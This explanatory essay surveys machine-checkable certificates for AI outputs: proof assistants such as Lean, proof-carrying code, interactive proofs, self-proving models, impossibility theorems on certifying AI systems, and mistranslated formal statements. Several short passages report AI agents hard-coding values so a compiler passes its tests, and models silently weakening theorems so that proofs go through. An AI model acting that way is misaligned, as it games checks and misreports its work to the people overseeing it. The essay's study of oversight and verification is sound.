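# Where machine-checkable certificates for AI outputs run out

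## What a machine-checkable certificate is and who proposes them for AI

A machine-checkable certificate is a piece of data, attached to a claim, that lets a simple program called the checker confirm a formal version of that claim, so people don't have to trust whoever produced it. Computer scientists have built certificates for decades, mostly to protect people against bugs in ordinary software. More recently, some researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence. An AI system that writes a program or proves a theorem would also produce a certificate, and people would rely on the checker instead of the AI system, because only the checker is small enough to understand.

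For example, the product 83 × 97 is a certificate for the claim "8051 is not prime". Anyone can check it by hand with one multiplication: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3 = 249 leaves 8051. Finding the factors takes longer, since someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before reaching 83. With numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but finding the factors is slow enough that widely used encryption has long relied on the difficulty.

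The factors 83 and 97 prove that 8051 is not prime, whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guesser or a chatbot that is wrong half the time. The checker rejects a bad certificate such as 83 × 96, because that product is 7968. A rejection means only that the certificate fails, not that 8051 is prime. The checker must also reject 1 × 8051, which multiplies correctly but proves nothing. Without that rule, it would accept 1 × 7 as proof that 7 is not prime. Logicians would call such a checker unsound, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement.

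### Proof assistants, kernels and axioms

Few interesting claims come down to one multiplication. For the rest, the usual certificate is a formal proof, and people write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. Lean and Rocq are two widely used ones. Here is the claim about 8051 in Lean:

```
theorem composite_8051 :
    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
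```

The first two lines name the theorem and formally state that there exist natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The third line is the proof. It supplies 83 and 97, and "by decide" makes Lean check the three remaining conditions by calculation. Lean reports an error if 97 is changed to 96.

Two programs handle that third line. "Decide" is a tactic, a helper program that searches for a proof and writes it out in Lean's core language. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks the written-out proof against the rules of the logic. A tactic can be enormous and full of bugs without doing any harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* traces this design to the de Bruijn criterion, which holds that one can believe a proof by relying only on the kernel, regardless of how the proof was found. An AI system that writes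 proofs is, like a tactic, an untrusted search procedure.

A kernel accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three, but users can add their own, including false ones. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, shows a user declaring a falsehood as an axiom and then proving in one more line that 2 = 5. The kernel is right to accept this proof, because 2 = 5 does follow from a falsehood. An accepted proof is therefore only as reliable as its axioms, and Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

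The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. The theorem above never mentions primes, so the reader has to recognize that "a product of two numbers greater than 1" means "not prime". That step is easy here, but no software performed it. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

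### How a proof differs from a test, a signature and a confidence score

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, criticized this method in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a note for a talk he had last given in 1962. He likened it to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers. Substitution can miss a counterexample. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, so it passes forty tests in a row, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

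Tests are even weaker when the program's author can see them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes a 100,000-line compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks, with values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. Hard-coding values for particular tests would not satisfy a proof that covers all inputs. Tests still have the advantage of running the real program on a real machine, whereas a proof concerns a mathematical description of it.

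A digital signature also differs from a certificate, because it shows who supplied a file and that nobody has altered it since. George Necula, who developed proof-carrying code (described below), objected that this rests on personal authority, and that trusted people and compilers make mistakes or are sometimes malicious. Any change to a signed file breaks the signature, but if someone alters both a program and its proof and the pair still passes the check, the altered program is safe too.

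A confidence score, such as a model's statement that it is 99% sure, is at best accurate on average. About one in a hundred of the claims given 99% is false, and the score doesn't identify which one. Errors also accumulate in long arguments. If each step of a 1,000-step proof is right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, the whole proof is right with probability of about 0.37. A kernel avoids this problem because it checks every step.

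### Three older versions of the idea

The theory of program checking began with Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checkers test whether a program P's output on a given input is correct, regardless of how P behaves on other inputs. A checker may use random numbers and may run P on further inputs.

A research-grant abstract on Grantome gives the standard illustration, in which P decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. P can support the answer "same" by supplying the matching of labels, which anyone can check, but it has no obvious evidence to supply for "different". To test that answer, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks P whether the result matches the first network. A correct P always gets this right if the networks differ. But if they are the same, the shuffled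 copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so P's answer disagrees with the coin half the time. The chance that a false "different" passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

Proof-carrying code came next. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let an operating system run fast machine code from untrusted suppliers, and Necula worked out the details in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The consumer, the party that will run the code, publishes a safety policy, such as which memory addresses a program may read. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys the policy. The consumer then computes from the code a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the code is safe. The consumer checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula, and can then run the code repeatedly with no further checks.

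The consumer computes the formula, so a dishonest supplier can't substitute a proof of something easier. Necula's consumer still has to trust the proof validator and the soundness of the policy, but not the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, brought the same attitude to everyday computing. A certifying algorithm returns its answer together with a witness, or certificate. One of their examples amounts to deciding whether a host can divide guests between two tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit at the same one. If the answer is yes, the seating plan is the witness. If it is no, the witness is a loop containing an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the loop must alternate between the tables, so with an odd number the last ends up at the same table as the first, and those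 two have quarrelled. McConnell and colleagues point out that the user only needs to see that such a loop makes the seating impossible, and needn't know the theorem that a loop exists whenever the seating is impossible.

Their interest came from an embarrassing error in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher had developed. Its program for testing whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly answered "no" for some networks. Users had accepted these answers partly because the published algorithm was known to be correct, but the error was in the program. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and work on the subject continues. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the idea to tools that verify software.

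### The case for certificates on AI outputs

Formal proof remained a specialist activity because, for most software, it cost more than living with the bugs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann gives the figures for seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a working day per line of code.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how an AI agent produced a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days. The researcher who wrote the paper had previously spent several months on a comparable proof. This time, the researcher gave the agent its next task and explained the reasoning in plain language when it got stuck, but wrote no proof code.

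In December 2025, Kleppmann concluded in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected proofs to become far cheaper and AI-written code to increase the need for them. He also thought language models were unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they make up and the model can try again. In his view, developers could eventually stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read compiler-generated machine code.

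Within a year, some research groups were working in roughly this way. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes AI-written proofs for two libraries in production use. These papers are good evidence for the first part of Kleppmann's prediction, that the cost would fall, but not yet evidence that ordinary software companies have changed their habits. Kleppmann expected culture to change more slowly.

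Human code review, the usual safeguard, is under strain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer doubled. Within months of the company announcing its goal, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The company did not reverse more changes than before, so the study doesn't show that quality suffered. But human attention did not grow with the volume of code, a limit that a certificate checker does not have.

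The other weakness of human review is that a fluent, confident argument can make a tired reader miss a gap, and language models are very good at producing such arguments. Style doesn't affect a kernel's check. This matters much more if an AI system may be trying to deceive than if the worst it does is make mistakes.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro assume that AI systems will come to surpass people at hacking, manipulation and deceit, and ask what people could still rely on. Their answer is mathematical proof, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. They cite a checker for standard mathematics that takes up 300 lines of Python. They propose that people write the specification (the formal statement of what a system must do), while AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker.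 Hardware would run only code that came with a valid proof. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the software half of this proposal "vericoding".

They go further and argue that this is the only path to controlling such systems. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they reason, if no proof of safety exists, then some sequence of events breaks the safety property, and a capable enough adversary may find it. Tests and track records don't help, because an adversary can fake evidence.

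The reasoning holds for a system that the axioms describe completely, but it has two practical limits. First, a proof can exist and still be far too long to find or store. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, and nothing guarantees a faster method than checking them one at a time. Second, the theorem applies to the description of the machine, so a machine that departs from its description can fail in ways the proof does not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect the inner workings of neural networks to be too messy to verify, so the systems they would deploy are mostly conventional programs, into which other AI has translated what the networks learned. When they wrote, it was an open question how much of a network's ability would survive that translation.

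Others have taken up parts of the programme. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" add a mathematical model of the system's environment, and *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching short cryptographic proofs to the actions of AI agents.

### The links between a claim and the world

Suppose an AI system claims that a program never crashes and attaches a proof that Lean accepts. Five conditions must hold before anyone relies on that claim.

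1. The claim must be of a kind that allows a certificate. "This program never crashes" may be, once someone has settled what counts as a crash. "This program is pleasant to use" is not.
2. The formal statement must say what the claim says. If it covers only inputs below a certain size, the program may crash on a larger one without contradicting the proof.
3. The proof must establish that exact statement, from axioms the reader accepts.
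4. The checker must be sound, and so must whatever it runs on.
5. The world must match the description. The proof concerns a mathematical model of the program, while the user runs a compiled file on a physical computer.

A kernel's acceptance settles only the third item, and only if the fourth holds and someone has checked the axioms. In the seating problem, a valid loop of five quarrels proves nothing about tonight's dinner if two of those guests made up last week. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which proposes Lean certificates for AI-assisted patent work, also warns that a verified calculation on wrong inputs can certify a wrong conclusion "with mathematical precision". Strength on one item can't make up for weakness on another. Better provers don't fix a badly chosen statement, and they may draw attention away from it. The researcher behind the four-day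 compiler proof warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem, without saying so, to make it easier to prove.

The sections that follow test these links in turn, starting with whether a claim can have a certificate at all.

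## Deciding whether a claim can have a certificate

A true claim can lack a usable certificate for three reasons. The checker's rules may allow no proof of it, the shortest proof may be too long for any computer to check, or a short proof may exist that nobody can find. The remedy for the first problem is new axioms or a weaker claim, for the second another way of checking, and for the third more searching. In practice, the second and third problems cause most of the trouble, though critics of certificates often cite Gödel and Turing, whose theorems concern only the first.

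### Programs that never stop

Whenever a program halts on a given input, a record of the run certifies that it halts. The record lists the contents of memory after every step, and the checker confirms that each line follows from the one before and that the program halts at the last line.

Some programs that never halt also have simple certificates. If a program starts at 0, adds 2 repeatedly and stops on reaching an odd number, a short proof that the number is always even shows that the program runs forever. But no sound system of certificates covers every program that runs forever. The argument for this, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, has four steps.

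1. Suppose a sound checker C reads a program p and a proposed certificate c, and always finishes. It accepts only if p runs forever when given its own text as input.
2. Build a program D that takes a program p and tries every possible string c, shortest first, running C on each. D halts as soon as C accepts one. If C never accepts, D searches forever.
3. Now give D its own text. If D halts, C has accepted a certificate that D runs forever on this input. That is false, so C would be unsound.
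4. Since C is sound, D runs forever. D therefore tries every string without finding one that C accepts, so the true claim "D runs forever on its own text" has no certificate.

A stronger checker may accept a certificate for D, but the same recipe then produces a new program that the stronger checker can't handle. The argument shows that no single sound checker can handle every program, but it doesn't produce a program that no sound checker can handle.

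It also assumes unlimited memory. On a real machine with no outside input, a program that doesn't halt must eventually return to an earlier state, and a record of the run up to that point certifies that it will loop forever. Such a record always exists for a program that doesn't halt, but it may be impossibly long because even a small memory has so many possible states.

### What Rice's and Gödel's theorems rule out

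Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. He proved that if a property concerns only what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property, so a universal bug detector is impossible.

Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, not properties of its text, such as whether it contains a loop. It allows proofs about particular programs, and for some properties it allows a certificate for every true "yes". For example, if a program outputs 7 when given 3, a record of the run certifies it. But certificates can't cover both answers for all programs, because a procedure could then search for both kinds at once until it found one, and so decide the question, which the theorem rules out. For "this program halts on every input", a sound system can cover neither all the true cases nor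 all the false ones.

In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that people understood most well-designed programs despite Rice's theorem. A programmer usually has a reason to expect a program to work, and that reason is often the outline of a proof. Fortnow thinks neural networks are different because people can mostly only observe their inputs and outputs. Training produces a network that performs well without producing a reason that anyone could turn into a proof.

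Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic and has rules a program can list. Some true statements have no proof in such a system. The program D supplies an example of such a statement if C is the checker for the system's proofs.

His second theorem is that the system can't prove its own consistency, which also follows from how D works. If D halted, the system would prove both that D halts, from the run record, and that D runs forever, from the certificate that D found. So if the system is consistent, D runs forever. The system can prove this implication, so if it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove that D runs forever. D would then find that proof and halt, and the system would be inconsistent.

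A proof assistant therefore can't prove its own consistency from its own axioms. People can still have good reasons to trust it, but those reasons have to come from outside those axioms. These theorems don't contradict the completeness theorem that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on, because that theorem covers only statements that hold in every model of the axioms. "D runs forever" is true of the ordinary whole numbers but false in some other models of the same axioms, so the completeness theorem doesn't cover it.

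*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts Turing's 1939 attempt to get around incompleteness. His method strengthens a system by adding the statement that it is consistent as a new axiom, then repeats this with the stronger system. With well-chosen extensions, every true statement that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers becomes provable at some stage. "D runs forever" has this form, because it means that D is still running after n steps, for every n. But no mechanical test can always identify which extensions are valid, so the difficulty moves from finding a proof to deciding which axioms to accept. Someone who receives a certificate from a strengthened system has to decide whether to accept each added axiom.

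### When the shortest proof may be too long

With two tables, the seating problem has a short certificate for either answer. A seating plan proves "yes", and a loop of quarrels linking an odd number of guests proves "no". With three tables, a plan still proves "yes", but nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every "no".

Computer scientists usually study this difference with logical formulas. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for its variables makes the whole formula true, and that choice is a short witness. For example, setting a and b to true satisfies all three of these conditions:

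- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b

Adding "not a or not b" makes the set unsatisfiable. The first and third conditions force b to be true, while the second and the new one force b to be false. This kind of argument is called resolution, and here it takes three steps. Listing every case always works too, but a formula with 300 variables has more than 10^90 cases.

The length of a proof also depends on the rules of the proof system. By the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons can't each have a separate hole if there are only n holes. Counting makes this obvious, but Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) notes that weak logical systems need exponentially long proofs of it. Resolution is one of those systems. So a claim that has only long proofs in one system may still have a short proof in another.

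The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this kind of checking to reading a proof in a book, with no chance to question the author. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. If satisfiability, which is in NP, were also in coNP, the two classes would be equal, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate in some proof system. Most researchers doubt this, but nobody has disproved it.

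The more famous question is whether P, the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, equals NP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because the record of a fast search that finds no solution would be a short certificate that none exists. But a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether unsatisfiable formulas always have short certificates.

Go Check Yourself still listed both questions as open on December 5, 2026, after AI had settled several related ones that fall. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. They show that circuits using only addition and multiplication cannot compute it if their size grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers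 had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

The step from there to P ≠ NP is still large. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result gives no technique for handling the full power of computation. Fortnow calls P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reports talk of results too dangerous to publish, but such rumours don't change the status of P versus NP.

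*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt in which AI agents produced 457 Lean-checked lemmas in about twenty hours. Maier sees no sign in those numbers that the answer is closer. Lean can certify that each lemma is true, but not that the lemmas help reach the answer.

One of the fall's results does bear on the length of certificates. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that, for some fixed c above zero, any algorithm for satisfiability with three variables per condition needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm takes fewer steps than that on large enough formulas, whatever c is, and also counts the solutions. A record of a run that ends with a count of zero certifies that the formula is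 unsatisfiable. For large n, such a record is much shorter than a list of all cases, but still far longer than any fixed power of n.

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm searches every case unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer can hold. Older solvers do better in practice. They handle many formulas from industry, and some write out a refutation for a separate program to check. The theory concerns the worst formulas of each size, so it doesn't predict whether a particular claim will have a short proof.

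### When a short proof exists but nobody can find it

A short certificate can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, but an outsider may never find them.

If P = NP and a practical algorithm showed it, the difference would largely disappear. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out that a program could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. Fortnow adds that AI models now find many proofs without such an algorithm, but with no guarantee of success. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), its AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. A strong prover's failure to find a proof is therefore weak evidence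 that a claim is false or unprovable.

The search for a proof may be easier if an AI system writes the program and its proof together. The system can then choose a design for which it knows a proof, much as the person who multiplies two primes already knows the factors. A system asked to prove something about a finished program can't choose the design.

### Checking by asking questions

A checker that can question the prover can verify claims for which nobody knows a short written certificate. The coin-tossing test for whether two networks differ works this way. A more general method is the sumcheck protocol, which Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990. It checks the sum of a polynomial over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1 without adding up the terms.

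Let g(x,y) = x + 2xy, with all arithmetic modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The values g(0,0), g(0,1), g(1,0) and g(1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which sum to 4. The prover claims this sum, and the exchange runs as follows.

1. The prover adds up over y only, leaving x as an unknown X. This gives g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 3X = 4X, and the prover sends the polynomial 4X.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1. The results, 0 and 4, add up to the claimed 4.
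3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. At X = 5 the polynomial is 20, so the prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 20.
4. The prover sends g(5,Y) = 5 + 10Y. At 0 and 1 this gives 5 and 15, which add up to 20.
5. The checker picks a second random number, say 3. At Y = 3 the polynomial is 35.
6. The checker calculates g(5,3) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 3 = 35 directly. The numbers agree, so the checker accepts.

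Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 5. The honest polynomial 4X would fail at step 2, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 5X. At the challenge 5, this gives 25, while the true value is 20. The prover must now defend 25 with another false polynomial, such as 5 + 15Y. At the challenge 3, this gives 50, but the checker's own calculation gives 35, so the checker rejects.

A false claim escapes detection only if a random challenge is a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Both are straight lines, and two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round and at most 2 in 101, just under 2%, over two rounds. A large enough prime makes it negligible. The checker must also reject any polynomial of higher degree than g allows, since a curve could meet the true line at many points.

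The checker saves little work with two variables. With a hundred, the full sum has about 10^30 terms, but the checker needs only a hundred rounds and one calculation of g.

This gives a way to check that a formula is unsatisfiable. Replacing "true" with 1, "false" with 0, "not a" with 1 − a and "and" with multiplication turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each satisfying choice and 0 for every other choice. Its sum over all choices is the number of solutions, which is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The prime has to be larger than the greatest possible count, because 101 solutions, for example, would count as zero modulo 101.

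Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such exchanges in the 1980s under the name interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, an honest prover can get the checker to accept a true claim, but no prover, however powerful, can get it to accept a false one with more than a small probability, called the soundness error. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, reports that Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a fast checker. PSPACE contains every problem a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games.

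Interaction reduces the checker's work but not the prover's, and an honest prover may still need to add up 10^30 terms. It also replaces certainty with a small chance of error. A saved transcript won't convince anyone else, because a reader can't tell whether the prover knew the challenges in advance. If the dishonest prover had known that the first challenge would be 5, it could have sent 60X + 23. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 23 and 83, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so it passes the check for the claimed sum of 5. At the challenge X = 5 it gives 323, which is 20 modulo 101. That is the true value, so the prover could complete the rest of the exchange honestly. Cryptographic proof systems can replace the live questions, but they need their own assumptions.

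Working tools now use these methods. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that examines the states a system can reach. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol's security properties in the proof assistant Isabelle, so users don't have to rely on a pen-and-paper argument that the checker is sound.

### Models that prove their own answers

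*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) considers using a language model as the prover. It defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed checker that the answer is right. A person writes the checker for one task and proves that its soundness error is small. The model learns to answer and prove through training, so it may not succeed every time.

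The definition therefore combines a worst-case guarantee with an average one. Soundness holds for every question and every model, including one designed with full knowledge of the checker and given unlimited computing power. The model's success rate, called Verifiability, is an average over typical questions. If the checker accepts the model's answers on a fraction β of questions, and the soundness error is s, then at least β − s of the model's answers are correct. Unlike a confidence score, the check protects the user on each individual answer, because a checker with a small soundness error will almost certainly reject any particular wrong answer.

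Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates exchanges that the checker accepted. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model produces its own exchanges and learns from those the checker accepts.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the answer. Such answers have a convenient certificate. For example, 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 because it divides both and 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so none can be larger than 53. In general, the certificate is a pair of integers that, when multiplied by the two original numbers and added, give the answer.

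According to Papernotes' research summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the best method was Annotated Transcript Learning, which adds intermediate working to the training examples. It reached 96% Verifiability, meaning that 96% of attempts convinced the checker. Some answers in the other 4% may still have been correct.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply certificates, but the task it used already had a fast algorithm and a simple proof of correctness. The theory extends to any problem in PSPACE, but someone still has to write a sound checker for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) identifies this reliance on hand-written checkers as a difference from its own approach, in which the checker also learns. A learned checker could cover vaguer tasks, but it lacks a hand-written checker's proof of soundness.

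People aren't ideal checkers either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who questions a language model, and notes that the classical theory assumes a checker that performs every step exactly. A tired reviewer does not meet that condition. A model trained with a checker but deployed without one also loses the guarantee, because soundness protects only the answers the checker examines.

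### Two impossibility theorems about AI

Two recent theorems apply the diagonal argument directly to AI. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, published at the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of those terms.

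- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate, whether or not they have proved it.
- A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a person has a provably correct solution. Missing a single instance disqualifies it.

The proof takes an AI system A that judges whether programs always halt, and builds a program G around it. G reads a program P and a record T. If T is a valid record of A concluding that P always halts, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns an output different from P's. Otherwise G halts at once.

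If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs only programs that A has correctly judged to halt. But an accurate A can never judge that G always halts. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that verdict, and G would have to return an output different from the one it returns. So A has to answer "don't know" about G, although anyone who trusts A can assume A is accurate and prove in a few lines that G always halts.

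That premise explains the whole difference between the people and the system. "If A is accurate, then G always halts" has an ordinary proof, and an AI system could attach a certificate for it. The people conclude that G always halts only because they assume that A is accurate, and by definition that assumption may rest on nothing more than good test results. If the assumption is wrong, their conclusion may be false. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish it from the older argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human insight exceeds any machine's. Adding the missing premise to A produces a new system, for which someone can build a new G.

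Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided A always halts and never enters such a state itself. They also cover systems that give probabilities. For any such system that always halts and whose probabilities are roughly right, they construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

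In their second theorem, Li and colleagues prove that no certifier can read any AI system's description and always decide correctly whether the system will keep its assigned goal forever. They take an arbitrary program P and build a system that simulates P one instruction at a time. The system takes action 0, as its assigned goal requires, for as long as P runs. If P halts, the system switches permanently to another goal and takes action 1. The system therefore keeps its goal forever exactly when P never halts, so such a certifier would solve the halting problem. Combining several certifiers doesn't help, because one program can simulate them all.

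A run record can prove that such a system will switch goals, but certificates face the same limit for systems that won't, because no sound set of certificates covers every one of them. The construction also stores the goal as a single digit, which makes it easy to read. For a trained neural network, someone would first have to define what its goal is.

Both theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all systems, but an obvious reply is that nobody needs one. Developers can instead build systems they know how to prove safe, or ask for a guarantee over a limited period.

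The reply succeeds against the theorem on future goals. Suppose a simple filter replaces every action the system takes with 0. A few lines are enough to prove that the filtered system never takes action 1, whether or not P halts. Li and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover restricted classes of systems, certifiers that may abstain, or controllers that change later behaviour. They also note that simulation can check any fixed number of steps. They still conclude that oversight must include checks during operation, because complete certification in advance is impossible. This conclusion doesn't follow for a system that has its own proof, although such a system may need checks for other reasons.

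The reply works less completely against Panigrahy and Sharan, because a time limit doesn't remove their result. For any number of steps T, they construct a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps. An accurate, trusted system must still answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for almost T steps itself. With more time, the system could simulate the program and find the answer, so the result only limits how quickly the system can establish it.

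Restricting the kind of program helps more, because G causes trouble only by using A's own verdicts, and ordinary software doesn't contain its verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that such self-reference may become plausible as AI systems become general-purpose. An AI agent that calls the same model that reviews it would be a step in that direction. Even then, an accurate verifier would abstain rather than issue a false certificate, so the theorem implies only that a user who runs nothing but certified code would refuse some harmless programs.

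Neither reply supplies a proof for the systems that people most want to certify. Simulation for a fixed period covers one sequence of inputs at a time, and a single 1,000-bit message has about 10^301 possible values. A guarantee covering every value needs a general argument for why the system behaves well, which training doesn't provide. A filter can supply such an argument if its designers can define the forbidden actions exactly. That is easy when the only actions are 0 and 1, but much harder when an AI agent sends emails or changes software.

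## Checking that a formal statement matches the claim

A valid proof may not prove the original claim, because it proves a formal translation of the claim, and the kernel can't check the translation. Researchers call a translation faithful if it means the same as the original.

A mismatch between the claim and the formal statement was less of a worry when mathematicians wrote formal statements slowly, by hand, for theorems they knew well. AI systems now do much of the translation from ordinary language into formal language, a process called autoformalisation. The same system may write the claim, the formal statement and the proof, and the reader may see only the claim and a report that Lean accepted a proof.

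### Two mistranslations

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such announcements, gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. Slightly rewritten, it is:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a and b to be positive fixes it.

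Lean accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement, but a sound kernel can't accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually notice that something was wrong. However, an AI system could disprove it in a line or two and wrongly report that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, both of which must be odd from 6 upwards. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading version that requires (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 5 − 8 is 0 and the condition holds whenever p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every n from 6 up, and the proof needs almost no number theory.

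All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. For example, 3 and 3 satisfy it at n = 20, even though they add up to 6. Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 and 3 had the right sum only for 6.

The Goldbach error is the more dangerous of the two because it weakens the statement and so makes the proof easier, whereas an error that makes a statement false blocks the proof. If an AI system keeps revising the statement and the proof until Lean accepts them, weakened statements are the most likely to pass. Proof-carrying code avoided this because the consumer computed the formula that the supplier had to prove. Nobody knows how to compute a formal statement from an English sentence as reliably.

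*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistranslations into 28 kinds. Some change the logic, for example by misusing "for every" or "there exists". Others drop a condition or add one. A third group comes from Lean's conventions, including subtraction that stops at 0 and operations that Lean carries out in an unexpected order.

### How often AI systems mistranslate

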